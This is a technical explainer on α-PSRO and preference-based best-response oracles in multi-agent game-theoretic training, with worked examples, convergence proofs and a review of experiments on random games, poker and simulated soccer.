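The meta-solver and the oracle in this example measure success differently. α-Rank at infinite α considers only which strategy wins, while a best response also depends on the margin. Muller and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with one that ignores margins too, which they call a preference-based best response, or PBR. For a single population with strategies sᵢ and weights πᵢ, it returns a strategy σ that maximises

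Σᵢ πᵢ 1[M¹(σ, sᵢ) > M²(σ, sᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if σ earns more than sᵢ when they meet, and 0 otherwise, so a strategy's score is the total weight of the strategies it beats. The search covers every strategy in the underlying game, including those not yet in the table.

The scores in the last round of the example are as follows, with the rate at which the population leaves each strategy for comparison.

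| Strategy | Weight | Replaced by | Rate of leaving | Beats | PBR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | B | 0.3 | C, D | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | C | 0.4 | A, D | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | A, D | 0.4 | B | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | A, B | 0.2 | C | 0.2 |
| X | not in table | none | – | A, B, C, D | 1 |

X has the highest score, so the oracle adds it. α-Rank then gives X all the weight, nothing beats it, and training stops with the right answer. The printed weights give A to D scores of 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so X still has the highest score with those weights.

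For the four strategies in the table, the PBR score equals the rate of leaving because the score measures how often the population arrives at a strategy, and arrivals and departures must balance in the long run. When the population plays a strategy that σ beats, a σ mutant is certain to take over once it appears, and all possible mutants are equally likely to appear. The flow into σ is therefore proportional to the total weight of the strategies it beats, which is its PBR score.

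X isn't in the table yet, so its score is the flow it would receive if someone added it while the population was still using the other four strategies in their current proportions. With five strategies, one mutant in four would be an X, and it would always succeed, so the population would move to X with probability 1/4 at each step. Muller and colleagues chose the objective so that the oracle would return strategies that α-Rank would score highly.

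The match is only approximate in general, because a strategy's long-run weight also depends on how quickly others replace it. A new strategy could beat most of the strategies in the table and still keep little weight if several of the rest beat it. A score of 1 avoids this problem because the new strategy then beats every strategy with positive weight, so none of them can replace it.

PBR produces many ties in the early rounds. Against C alone, A, D and X all score 1, because winning by 0.1 counts as much as winning by 10. Muller and colleagues add D, A and B before X, as before, but a PBR oracle could also return X in the first round. In this game, the oracle finds X whichever order it follows. X scores 1 in every round until it is added, and no strategy already in the table can score as much, because it can't beat itself. Each round therefore adds a new strategy, and at most three others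 can come before X.

### Training a policy to win more often

PBR is harder to use in practice than a best-response oracle. Reinforcement learning usually maximises an average payoff, so it approximates a best response rather than PBR. In games small enough to write out as a table, Muller and colleagues calculated PBR exactly by trying every strategy a player has. Trying every strategy is impossible in a game like soccer when each strategy is a neural network.

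In some games, ordinary training happens to give the right result. This is true if one of any two strategies always beats the other, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. A strategy's average payoff then equals the total weight of the strategies it beats, so training that maximises average payoff also maximises this weight.

Muller and colleagues prove a similar result for symmetric games in which each strategy has a skill level and payoffs depend only on the difference in skill, never falling as that difference grows. In these games, any best response is also a PBR, but the reverse may not hold. Against a single weak opponent, for example, every stronger strategy can be a PBR, but if payoffs rise strictly with skill, only the strongest is a best response. A PBR oracle might therefore move up one skill level at a time, whereas a best-response oracle would go straight to the top.

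Maximising the average win rate and maximising the PBR score can conflict when chance affects who wins. Suppose the meta-solver gives two opponents equal weight. One candidate policy wins 99% of its games against the first and 49% against the second, while another wins 51% against both. Ordinary training favours the first candidate because its average win rate is 74%, compared with 51% for the second. But the second candidate has the higher PBR score, 1 compared with 1/2, because it wins more often than it loses against both opponents, while the first candidate does so against only one.

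It would also be hard to train directly for the second result. An average win rate improves a little with each game won, but the PBR score changes only when a policy's win rate against a particular opponent crosses 50%. A single game provides very little information about whether that has happened, and estimating the win rate with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 10,000 simulated games against that opponent. Muller and colleagues suggest adapting methods from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from comparisons between outcomes instead of numerical rewards.

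### Several populations and several sinks

When each player has a separate population, α-Rank's weights apply to whole profiles, and the oracle has to find new policies for each player. PBR then compares a new policy with the one that the player already uses in each profile, while everyone else stays the same. For player k, the oracle returns a policy σ that maximises

Σᵢ πᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ 1[Mᵏ(σ, sᵢ⁻ᵏ) > Mᵏ(sᵢᵏ, sᵢ⁻ᵏ)]

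The first payoff is what player k would earn by switching to σ in profile sᵢ, and the second is what they earn there now. The score is the total weight of the profiles in which player k would gain by switching. The score again matches the flow in α-Rank's chain, here into all the profiles that player k can reach by switching to σ.

An ordinary best response uses only the other players' policies in each profile. PBR also needs player k's own policy, because a new policy may do better than player k's current one in one profile and worse in another.

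The superscript l indexes the sink components, since a table with several populations can have more than one. Muller and colleagues run the oracle separately for each sink, using only the weights πᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ of the profiles in sink l, so each round can add one new policy per player for every sink. They call the complete method α-PSRO because it is PSRO with α-Rank as the meta-solver and PBR as the oracle.

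Treating the sinks separately makes the new policies more varied. Suppose there are two sinks with half the weight each, and one candidate improves on every profile in the first sink while another improves on every profile in the second. If the oracle pooled the sinks, each candidate would score 1/2 and the oracle would add only one of them. When it runs on each sink separately, it adds both, because each candidate needs to do well in only one sink.

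It also makes training less dependent on how α-Rank divides the weight between sinks, which varies with the type of noise. Multiplying all the weights in a sink by the same number doesn't change which policy scores highest there, so a sink with 1% of the weight gets new policies just as one with 99% does, as long as its weight isn't rounded to zero.

The drawback is that the table grows faster when there are more sinks. With three players, ten policies each and two sinks, a round can raise the number of profiles from 1,000 to 1,728, compared with 1,331 if there were only one sink.

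### The matching game, learned from one profile

The three-player matching game is small enough that we can follow α-PSRO from start to finish. Players 1 and 2 each want to match the next player, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If each player starts with only Heads, the table contains a single profile, HHH.

| Round | Profiles in the table | α-Rank weights | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
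| 1 | HHH | HHH: 1 | Tails for player 3 |
| 2 | HHH, HHT | HHT: 1 | Tails for player 2 |
| 3 | HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT | HTT: 1 | Tails for player 1 |
| 4 | All eight | 1/6 for each profile on the cycle | None |

In the first round, players 1 and 2 already match the players they want to match, so Tails scores 0 for both. Player 3 would gain by showing Tails, so it scores 1 for player 3. The program for calculating PBR returns a strategy only if its score is above zero, so players 1 and 2 get no new strategy.

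After player 3 gets Tails, α-Rank puts all the weight on HHT. This profile is a sink of the current table only because player 2 has no strategy but Heads. The oracle searches the full game, where HHT isn't a sink, and finds that player 2 would do better with Tails. Adding that strategy lets player 2 move from HHT to HTT, where player 1 would gain by switching.

Once player 1 also has Tails, the table contains the whole game, so α-Rank's weights cover the full cycle. Some PBR scores are still positive because, for example, player 3 would gain by switching to Tails at HHH. But no player has strategies left to add, so α-PSRO stops.

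Ordinary best responses would add the same three strategies in the same order, because until the last round all the weight is on one profile, and the only player who could gain has only one alternative. The oracles can differ only when a player has several improvements to choose from, or when the weight is spread over several profiles in which different replies are better.

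## When is that training guaranteed to find what α-Rank would select?

α-PSRO stops when the oracle returns no new strategy for any player. This always happens eventually in a finite game, because every earlier round adds at least one strategy. But the final table may lack the profiles that α-Rank would favour in the full game. At infinite α, those profiles belong to the sinks of the full game's response graph, so Muller and colleagues judge training by the sinks it finds. Training converges fully to a sink if the final table contains every profile in it, and partially if the table contains at least a cycle from it. For a sink with a single profile, the two mean the same thing.

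### What partial convergence can miss

Suppose a fifth program, E, joins the four from the earlier comparison with Nash equilibrium. E beats A and loses to the others, so all five belong to one sink.

| Program | Beats | α-Rank score without E | PBR score before E joins | α-Rank score with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B | A, D, E | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| C | B, E | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
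| D | C, E | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| E | A | – | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Training that starts with C can add D, then A, then B, because each beats the program that has all the weight at the time. E then has a PBR score of 0.3 because it beats only A. B and C both score 0.4, but they are already in the table, so the oracle returns nothing new and training stops.

The table contains a cycle from the sink, so training has converged partially. But α-Rank places A above C in the table and C above A in the full game. Although E has only 6% of the weight in the full game, it changes the order because it can take over from A.

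### From one member of a sink to a cycle

Muller and colleagues proved that if the table ever contains one profile from a sink, training will converge at least partially to that sink. This holds for any number of players.

No arrow leaves the full game's sink, and the table's arrows are a subset of the full game's, so following them from that profile never leads out of the sink. The table therefore has its own sink inside the full game's. Any strategy that improves on a profile in the table's sink leads to another profile in the full game's sink.

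Training can't get stuck on a single profile when the full game's sink contains others. In that case, some arrow leaves the profile in the full game, so at least one player has a strategy with a positive PBR score. Strategies already in the table score zero because no arrow within the table leaves the profile, so the oracle must return a new strategy. Training can therefore stop only when the table's sink is a cycle or is the full game's entire sink.

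The argument depends on running the oracle separately for each of the table's sinks. If the oracle pooled the sinks, a strategy already in the table could outscore the new one by doing well in a different sink.

With a single population, training also always reaches the sink. The game has only one sink, and if no strategies tie, each of its members beats every strategy outside it. As long as the table contains none of these members, each of them has a PBR score of 1. Every strategy in the table scores less than 1. A strategy with positive weight can't beat itself, and one with zero weight can't beat any strategy that has weight, because then an arrow would lead out of the table's sink. So the oracle returns a new strategy in every round. The new strategy may not belong to the game's sink, but the strategies outside it eventually run out, so the oracle must then return a member.

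### A sink that training never reaches

This proof doesn't extend to several populations, because a profile in the sink may be more than one switch away from every profile in the table. The oracle evaluates one switch by one player at a time, so it doesn't count any benefit that comes only after another player has responded.

Muller and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a game with three players, each with three strategies, where the only sink is the profile (3, 2, 3). The numbers are the strategies of players 1, 2 and 3 in order. The arrows below show the steps they describe, and no player gains by switching from a listed profile to an unlisted one.

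| Profile | Switches that raise the player's payoff |
|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | Player 2, to (2, 2, 1) |
| (2, 2, 1) | Player 3, to (2, 2, 2) |
| (2, 2, 2) | Player 1, to (1, 2, 2) |
| (1, 2, 2) | Player 3, to (1, 2, 1) |
| (1, 2, 1) | Player 1, to (2, 2, 1) or (3, 2, 1); player 2, to (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 1) | Player 1, to (2, 1, 1) |
| (3, 2, 1) | Player 1, to (2, 2, 1); player 3, to (3, 2, 3) |
| (3, 2, 3) | None |

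Training starts with one strategy per player and goes as follows.

| Round | Player 1 has | Player 2 has | Player 3 has | α-Rank's weight | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | All on (2, 1, 1) | 2 for player 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | All on (2, 2, 1) | 2 for player 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | All on (2, 2, 2) | 1 for player 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Spread over six profiles | None |

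In the fourth round, the first six profiles in the list of arrows form a cycle, with a shortcut from (1, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 1). α-Rank gives 2/9 each to (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 2), and 1/9 each to the other three.

The only route from this cycle to the sink starts at (1, 2, 1), where player 1 would have to switch to strategy 3. Player 3 would then gain by also switching to strategy 3. But player 1's strategy 3 is an improvement only at (1, 2, 1), so its PBR score is 1/9. Strategy 2 is an improvement at both (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and strategy 1 is an improvement at (2, 2, 2), so each scores 2/9. The oracle therefore returns strategy 1 or strategy 2, both of which player 1 already has. Player 3's strategy 3 scores zero because it helps only when player 1 uses strategy 3.

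Training therefore stops without finding any part of the sink. The final ranking divides all its weight among six profiles that get no weight in the full game. Muller and colleagues connect this to shadowing, a problem in cooperative learning where agents miss a good joint outcome because the individual actions that lead to it look poor against what the others currently do.

### Requiring a new strategy

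Their fix is a novelty-bound oracle. It returns the strategy with the highest PBR score among those that the player doesn't yet have and that score above zero. A strategy already in the table can then no longer keep a new one from being added.

In the three-player game, the novelty-bound oracle adds strategy 3 for player 1 in the fourth round, even though that strategy scores only 1/9. The profile (3, 2, 1) then joins the cycle with a weight of 1/13. As a result, strategy 3 for player 3 now scores 1/13, and the oracle adds it in the next round. The table then contains (3, 2, 3), which receives all the weight.

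Muller and colleagues proved that with this oracle, training converges fully to at least one sink, for any number of players. When training stops, no strategy outside the table improves on any profile in the table's sinks. So in the full game, no arrow leads from these sinks to a profile outside the table. No arrow leads from any of them to the rest of the table either, because each is a sink there. Each is therefore a sink of the full game, and the table contains all of it.

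This argument holds if the oracle returns any new strategy with a positive score, not just the one with the highest score. PSRO with Nash equilibria has a similarly lenient condition. Bighashdel and colleagues note that in finite games it will reach an equilibrium as long as the oracle always has some chance of finding a beneficial deviation when one exists.

The theorem doesn't determine which sink training finds, so training can converge fully and still miss everything that α-Rank would select. In the earlier example of two firms choosing a technology, if both start with Y, a firm that switches to X alone earns 0 instead of 1. X therefore has a PBR score of zero, and training stops at once. It has fully converged, because the profile where both use Y is a sink. But for very large α, the fixation formula gives all the weight in the full game to the profile where both use X.

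Training can also fail to find what α-Rank selects when strategies tie, because PBR counts only strict gains, whereas α-Rank's populations can drift between strategies that earn the same. So in the earlier game with the rows Up and Down, training that starts at Up-Left stops there, although α-Rank gives all the weight to Down-Right. The theorem holds for this game only if we draw no arrows for ties, which makes Up-Left a sink.

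### The cost of full convergence

The novelty-bound oracle can add a large part of the game. In the three-player example, the final table has 18 of the 27 profiles, although the sink has only one. The oracle adds any strategy that improves on even one profile with nonzero weight, so in the worst case the table grows into the full game.

Some of the added strategies may be poor. In another example from Muller and colleagues, one player has an extra strategy, X, in a zero-sum game like matching pennies. These are the row player's payoffs, with the example's small number ε set to 0.1.

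| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | −1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | −1 |
| **X** | −0.1 | −0.05 |

X always loses a little. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B earns 0 on average, which is better than X whatever the opponent does. If the table contains A and B for both players, PSRO with Nash equilibria and ordinary best responses finds the coin toss and never adds X. But X improves on both profiles where the row player loses 1. This gives it a PBR score of 1/2, compared with 1/4 each for A and B, so even the original PBR oracle adds it. X also gets a quarter of α-Rank's weight in the full game, so training has correctly found what α-Rank selects. Whether X is worth simulating depends on whether the user wants a description of adapting populations or a good way to play.

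Double oracle, the equilibrium-based method, can also require a lot of computation. Bighashdel and colleagues note that it too may include every strategy, and they cite a proof that it can take exponentially many rounds in some games that unfold over time. But it can stop as soon as it finds an equilibrium, which may use only a few strategies. Full convergence to α-Rank's selection requires every profile in a sink, so a large sink always means a large table.

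### When ordinary training is enough

All these guarantees assume an exact oracle, which is impractical when there are too many strategies to try one by one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can replace the exact oracle in games where every best response is also a PBR.

Muller and colleagues describe two classes of such games: win-loss games, where the winner earns 1 and the loser 0, and games decided by differences in skill. Both results apply only to symmetric two-player games with a single population.

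In win-loss games, a strategy's average payoff equals its PBR score unless it can meet itself, because symmetry then requires both sides to get the same payoff. If each gets 1/2, the average payoff of a strategy already in the table exceeds its PBR score by half its weight.

This can change the oracle's choice. With A to D in the table, B's PBR score is 0.4, but its average payoff is 0.6. A new program that beat only B and D would have a PBR score of 0.5 and an average payoff of 0.5. PBR would add it, but ordinary training would return B and stop.

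Even so, ordinary training in this class always reaches the sink. As long as the table contains no member of the sink, any member of the sink would beat every strategy in the table and score 1 on average. Strategies already in the table score less, because those with weight draw against themselves and those without weight lose to those with it.

In games decided by skill, a more skilled strategy does at least as well against every opponent as a less skilled one, so a best response earns as much as possible against each opponent. Muller and colleagues conclude that a best response also beats every opponent that any strategy could beat.

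That conclusion needs a further condition, such as payoffs that are zero-sum or that rise strictly with the difference in skill. Suppose instead that a player earns 0 if the opponent is more than one level better, and 1 otherwise. Against an opponent at level 0, every strategy from level 0 upwards earns 1, so all of them are best responses. But the opponent earns 0 only against strategies above level 1, so only those are PBRs.

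### Learning from wins

Preference-based reinforcement learning is closer to PBR. Suppose an agent maximises its probability of winning against an opponent drawn according to α-Rank's weights. For a policy σ, that probability is

Σᵢ πᵢ P(σ beats sᵢ)

If neither the game nor the policies involve chance, each P is either 0 or 1, and the sum is exactly the PBR score. Muller and colleagues proved this for symmetric games in which one side wins and the other loses. The result would apply to Go programs that never randomise. In poker, the random deal makes each P a fraction, so the agent maximises an average win rate, which can favour a different policy from the one PBR selects.

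None of these results covers games with three or more players, or separate populations. For games without chance, the idea is simple to extend because the table already contains what player k earns in each profile. A training program could draw a profile according to the weights, replace player k's policy with the one in training, and give a reward of 1 if the new policy earns more than the recorded payoff and 0 otherwise. The average reward would be the PBR score for player k.

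This method also fails when payoffs depend on chance, because a policy can beat the recorded payoff in most games and still have a lower average. Suppose the current policy's recorded payoff is 3. A policy that earns 10 in 40% of games and nothing in the rest averages 4, which is better, but it gets the reward in only 40% of games. A policy that earns 3.1 in 90% of games and nothing in the rest averages 2.79, which is worse, but it gets the reward in 90% of games.

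The novelty requirement is also hard to apply to neural networks. A tiny change to a network produces a technically new policy that plays almost exactly like the old one. If the strategies in the three-player game were networks, a near copy of player 1's strategy 2 would count as new and still score higher than strategy 3. The oracle could keep adding such copies for a very long time.

Training against one profile at a time wouldn't solve this. The route to the sink requires player 1's second-best reply at (1, 2, 1), which is strategy 3, but a program that looks for the highest payoff would return strategy 2 again.

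### Later oracles

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) offers a way to measure how different a new strategy is. It compares strategies by their rows in the payoff table M, and defines the diversity of a set as

Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹)

Here I is the identity matrix, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The result is the expected size of a random sample that tends not to include strategies with similar rows together, so near copies add little. For Rock-Paper-Scissors, the diversity is 1.5. Adding a second copy of Rock raises it to only 1.67, but adding instead a new strategy that earns 2/5 against each of the original three raises it to 2.15.

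To use this measure with α-Rank, the oracle first multiplies each strategy's row by e raised to its PBR score. It then returns the strategy that makes the set most diverse, so it favours strategies that are both different and successful.

The accompanying theorem guarantees partial convergence in symmetric two-player games, which the original PBR oracle already achieves. It doesn't cover games like the three-player example. The proof leaves out strategies with a quality of zero, but an exponential is never zero, so the oracle needs a separate rule to exclude strategies with a PBR score of zero.

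This oracle still has to go through every strategy, so the researchers tested it only on randomly generated zero-sum games in table form. The oracle found more of the sinks than α-PSRO, which often kept returning to the same cycles. However, they ran α-PSRO without the novelty bound, so the comparison doesn't show whether measuring diversity works better than requiring a new strategy.

Other research has changed what the oracle maximises without aiming at α-Rank's sinks. Wellman and colleagues describe work showing that objectives other than a player's own payoff can steer training towards solutions with desired qualities. They also warn that a given meta-solver may not make progress from one round to the next. *A-PSRO* (2023) uses an advantage function to find new strategies, but for games in table form.

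Recent work on PSRO still uses ordinary best responses, even with many players. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) allows any number of players and approximates each player's best response with reinforcement learning. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) covers only two-player zero-sum games, where Nash equilibria are easiest to compute. Joint PSRO (JPSRO) does not need PBR in general-sum games because it trains towards correlated equilibria, for which an oracle that maximises average payoff is enough.

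## How well has training with α-Rank worked in experiments?

In small poker games, training against α-Rank's weights has brought players close to a Nash equilibrium about as fast as training against Nash equilibria. This result and most of the other evidence come from Muller and colleagues, who ran three sets of experiments. They tested PBR only on random payoff tables, so their experiments don't show how the complete α-PSRO method performs in a game like poker or soccer.

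| Games | Oracle | What they compared | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tables, 2 to 5 players | PBR or ordinary best response | The two oracles | Whether training reached a sink |
| Kuhn and Leduc poker, 2 to 5 players | Ordinary best response | Meta-solvers | Distance from a Nash equilibrium |
| Simulated soccer | Reinforcement learning | α-Rank and equal weights | Matches between the trained teams |

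### Random games

The largest random games had five players with 30 strategies each, for a total of 30⁵ (24.3 million) profiles. Muller and colleagues generated a million games for each combination of player count and strategy count. They ran ten trials per game, each starting from a random profile and ending when the oracle returned no new strategies.

The payoffs in these games have two parts. The first is the strength of a player's own strategy minus the average strength of the others' strategies, where each strategy's strength is drawn from around 0 or around 1. With this part alone, all players would use their strongest strategy, and that profile would be the only sink. The second part adds random numbers that depend on the whole profile, which creates cycles and makes the games general-sum.

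Muller and colleagues used two measures. The first, α-Conv, asks whether the full game contains a strategy with a higher PBR score than any the player already has:

α-Conv = Σₖ (highest PBR score of any strategy for player k − highest PBR score of k's strategies in the table)

The second measure, the PCS-score, is the share of profiles in the table's sinks that also belong to a sink of the full game. The examples in the previous two sections show how the measures differ.

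| Example | Oracle | α-Conv at the end | PCS-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strategies, where X beats the rest | Best response | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 of 4 |
| The same | PBR | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Three players, with a sink at (3, 2, 3) | PBR | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| The same | Novelty-bound PBR | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Programs A to E, where training misses E | PBR | 0 | 4 of 4 |

In the third row, α-Conv is zero even though training has found no part of the sink. Muller and colleagues introduced the PCS-score because of this problem. α-Conv also favours PBR by design. PBR stops when no new strategy scores higher than those in the table, and α-Conv is then automatically zero if the table has only one sink. A best-response oracle has a different stopping condition and may leave α-Conv well above zero, as in the first row.

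The PCS-score is therefore the fairer way to compare the two oracles. PBR scored higher for every number of strategies. Scores were usually above 95% or below 5%.

This pattern arises because, as the previous section explained, arrows in the table never lead out of a sink of the full game. Each sink of the table is therefore either entirely right or entirely wrong. Intermediate scores are possible only when the table has several sinks, some right and some wrong.

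Muller and colleagues conclude that PBR finds a larger part of what α-Rank would select. The PCS-score doesn't quite measure this, because it leaves out any profiles missing from the table. In the last row of the examples, the score is 100% although training never found E. The scores do show that PBR more often leads training to a sink of the full game.

They also show that PBR sometimes fails. Muller and colleagues' code for PBR searches all of a player's strategies, including those already in the table, so this experiment used the original oracle rather than the novelty-bound one. The novelty-bound oracle always reaches a sink.

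### Measuring distance from a Nash equilibrium

For poker, Muller and colleagues used a measure called NashConv. It adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay the same:

NashConv(π) = Σₖ (max Mᵏ(σ, π⁻ᵏ) − Mᵏ(π))

The maximum is over all of player k's strategies σ in the full game. If the players choose independently, NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Some papers, such as *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use the average gain per player instead of the total, so a NashConv of 0.3 with three players becomes 0.1.

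α-Rank isn't designed to make NashConv small. If both players in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors use the α-Rank scores as a mixed strategy, each could gain 1/6 by always choosing Rock, so NashConv is 1/3. More training can't reduce it, because the table already contains the whole game.

NashConv also doesn't measure any benefit from correlation. In the three-player matching game, each player averages 2/3 under α-Rank's weights but would earn only 1/2 by always making the same choice. Applying the formula directly to these weights gives 3 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −1/2, which can't be a distance because it is negative. If we instead turn the weights into a separate mixed strategy for each player, the result is the Nash equilibrium, so NashConv is 0, but each player earns only 1/2.

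### Poker

Kuhn poker with K players uses K + 1 cards. Each player receives one card, pays one chip to enter, and has one more chip to bet. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins. Leduc poker has two betting rounds, with bets of 2 chips in the first and 4 in the second, and a shared card is revealed between them. Two-player Kuhn poker has only 12 situations in which a player may have to act, counting situations that look the same to that player as one. Two-player Leduc has 936, and three-player Leduc has 25,800.

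These games are small enough for a program to calculate exact best responses by going through every possible continuation. Muller and colleagues used this ordinary best-response oracle throughout and changed only the meta-solver. They compared α-Rank with the following:

- An exact Nash equilibrium, for two players only.
- Uniform weights, which turn PSRO into fictitious play.
- Projected replicator dynamics (PRD), which approximates an equilibrium by simulating populations that change over time.
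- Rectified Nash, which trains each policy only against opponents that it already beats or ties with.
- Rectified PRD, which applies the same restriction to the weights from PRD.

Because the rectified methods can add several policies in one round, the comparisons are between runs with the same total number of policies.

| Game | How NashConv changed |
|---|---|
| Kuhn, 2 players | α-Rank, Nash and PRD fell towards zero at about the same rate. Uniform was slower, rectified PRD was very slow, and rectified Nash hardly changed. |
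| Leduc, 2 players | α-Rank performed similarly to Nash. |
| Kuhn, 3 to 5 players | α-Rank and PRD both did well. |
| Leduc, 3 players | α-Rank fell fastest. Uniform was second for most of training, and PRD eventually reached a similar level. |

The results in two-player poker games are encouraging for α-Rank because it did about as well as Nash on a measure that favours Nash. Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors shows that this can't happen in every game, so the poker results may not hold in others.

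α-Rank has a clear lead only in three-player Leduc. This was the largest of the games with more than two players, and games with more than two players are where an alternative to Nash is most needed. However, part of the lead may be due to how Muller and colleagues configured PRD. Lanctot and colleagues had designed PRD to keep some weight on every policy, but in these runs the minimum weight was below 10⁻¹⁰, which is practically zero. Muller and colleagues also point out that PRD's simulated populations can behave chaotically, which makes it hard to tell when to stop the simulation. α-Rank avoids this because it calculates its weights by solving linear equations.

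The results are averages of only two runs. Muller and colleagues considered two enough because the oracle was exact and the average payoffs barely change when enough games are simulated. They repeated the runs mainly to allow for differences in rounding between computers. But they simulated only 100 games for each payoff. A player wins or loses at least one chip in every hand of two-player Kuhn poker, so the estimated payoff between two evenly matched policies has a standard error of at least 0.1 chips. Two runs are too few to show how much such errors affect the curves.

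### Separating the policies from their weights

NashConv depends on which policies training has found and how the meta-solver weights them. In biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, the game's three strategies have a NashConv of 1/3 with α-Rank's weights and 0 with Nash weights. If one meta-solver's NashConv curve is lower than another's, training with that meta-solver may have found better policies, or the meta-solver may only have weighted similar policies differently.

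Bighashdel and colleagues describe a measure proposed by Wang and Wellman that removes this ambiguity. It scores each table by the mixture of its policies that leaves players the least to gain by deviating in the full game, whichever meta-solver guided the training. Both tables in the Rock-Paper-Scissors example would then score 0. Muller and colleagues didn't use this measure, so their poker results don't show whether training with α-Rank produces better policies than training with Nash.

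The results also can't show whether training found what α-Rank would select, because that would require measuring sinks, as researchers did in the random games. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) makes the related point that what PSRO achieves depends mainly on how researchers evaluate it. Its example is Muller and colleagues' work, where one can choose α-Rank as the meta-solver and still measure convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

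### Why rectified Nash stalled

Rectified Nash was meant to produce a varied set of policies, each building on its own strengths. In two-player Kuhn poker, it found only five different policies, including the two random ones it started with. Muller and colleagues traced the first few rounds to find out why.

Both players start with a random policy, and each then adds a best response to the other's random policy. These are player 1's estimated average winnings per hand after the first round.

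| | Player 2: random | Player 2: first best response |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: random** | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| **Player 1: first best response** | 0.49 | −0.18 |

Player 2's best response beats both of player 1's policies. Under the rectified rule, player 1 can therefore train only against player 2's random policy, and it already has the best response to that. Player 2 finds one more policy, which also beats everything player 1 has. From then on, player 1 keeps relearning the same policy, so player 2 has nothing new to respond to.

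Muller and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the two players' positions, since rectified Nash was designed for symmetric games. In Kuhn poker, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even if both play perfectly. Once player 2 has a perfect policy, player 1 cannot beat or tie with it on average, so player 1 would never train against the opponent that matters most.

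Rectified Nash can also stall in symmetric games. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* discusses a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a fourth strategy that earns 2/5 against each of the other three. If the table contains only the original three, the equilibrium weights them equally. A policy that builds on Rock trains only against the strategies Rock ties or beats, which are Rock and Scissors. Against that pair, Rock averages 1/2 and the fourth strategy only 2/5, so training returns Rock. The same happens for Paper and Scissors. An ordinary best response to all three opponents would be the fourth strategy, which averages 2/5 against them while the others average 0.

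Errors in the payoffs occasionally helped rectified Nash. When Muller and colleagues estimated each payoff from only about 10 simulated games, rectified Nash escaped its loop in a few runs and reached a low NashConv.

### Soccer

Muller and colleagues trained 32 soccer agents at the same time in the MuJoCo simulator, using deep reinforcement learning. Each team consisted of copies of one agent, so the meta-game had two players, one for each team. Its payoffs were win rates, usually estimated from 10 to 100 matches.

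Each call to the oracle consisted of a billion learning steps. The 32 agents spent half of their training playing one another and half playing opponents that the meta-solver chose from the table. After each call, the three best agents joined the table, and all 32 continued training.

Muller and colleagues trained one set of agents with α-Rank as the meta-solver and another with uniform weights, in games with three players on each side. They then had the best eight agents from each set play each other. The agents trained with α-Rank did clearly better.

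The two methods differed in more than their choice of opponents, which makes this result harder to interpret. The α-Rank version also used α-Rank to pick the three agents that joined the table, while the uniform version used a method based on Nash equilibria. Better selection could explain some of the difference in results. Muller and colleagues also judged the final matches partly by the 16 agents' α-Rank scores, which favour agents that beat the others, even if only narrowly.

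The oracle also used ordinary reinforcement learning instead of PBR. The experiment therefore suggests that α-Rank can be useful for choosing opponents in a complex game, but it doesn't test the theory behind α-PSRO.

In a second experiment, with two players on each side, Muller and colleagues compared agents trained using α-Rank with agents that trained only against one another. They charted the win rates but did not discuss them. They call the soccer results preliminary and say that firm conclusions would need more extensive experiments, including ones that remove individual parts of the method to see what each contributes.

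### Later training experiments

Few later experiments have used α-Rank to choose training opponents. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) reports one, which tested the diversity-seeking oracle from the previous section. In 20 runs of 50 rounds each on random two-player zero-sum games, with α set to infinity, that oracle had a higher PCS-score than α-PSRO without the novelty bound. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give their numerical values.

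The paper describes the PCS-score as the number of sinks found, but a two-player zero-sum game without ties has only one sink. To see why, suppose there were two, containing the profiles (a, b) and (c, d). The profiles (a, d) and (c, b) each differ from both of these by one player's switch. No arrow can leave either sink, so all four arrows must lead from (a, d) and (c, b) to (a, b) and (c, d). If M is the row player's payoff, this requires

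M(a, b) > M(c, b) > M(c, d) > M(a, d) > M(a, b)

which is impossible. The table is also a zero-sum game, so it has only one sink too. By Muller and colleagues' definition, each run must then score either 0 or 1, and the average is simply the proportion of runs that reached the game's sink. The results therefore suggest that seeking diversity helps training reach the sink more often, but they don't show how much of it training found.

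Bighashdel and colleagues list six ways of encouraging diversity in PSRO, all compatible with Nash equilibria, but mark only two as compatible with α-Rank. Those two are the measure from this experiment and a more general one that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) contains the largest later comparison of meta-solvers. The researchers had a language model write and revise the code for a meta-solver, then simplified the result by hand. They compared both versions with α-Rank, uniform weights, PRD, regret matching and, in two-player games, exact Nash equilibria. All the methods used exact best responses, and the researchers measured the average amount a player could gain by deviating.

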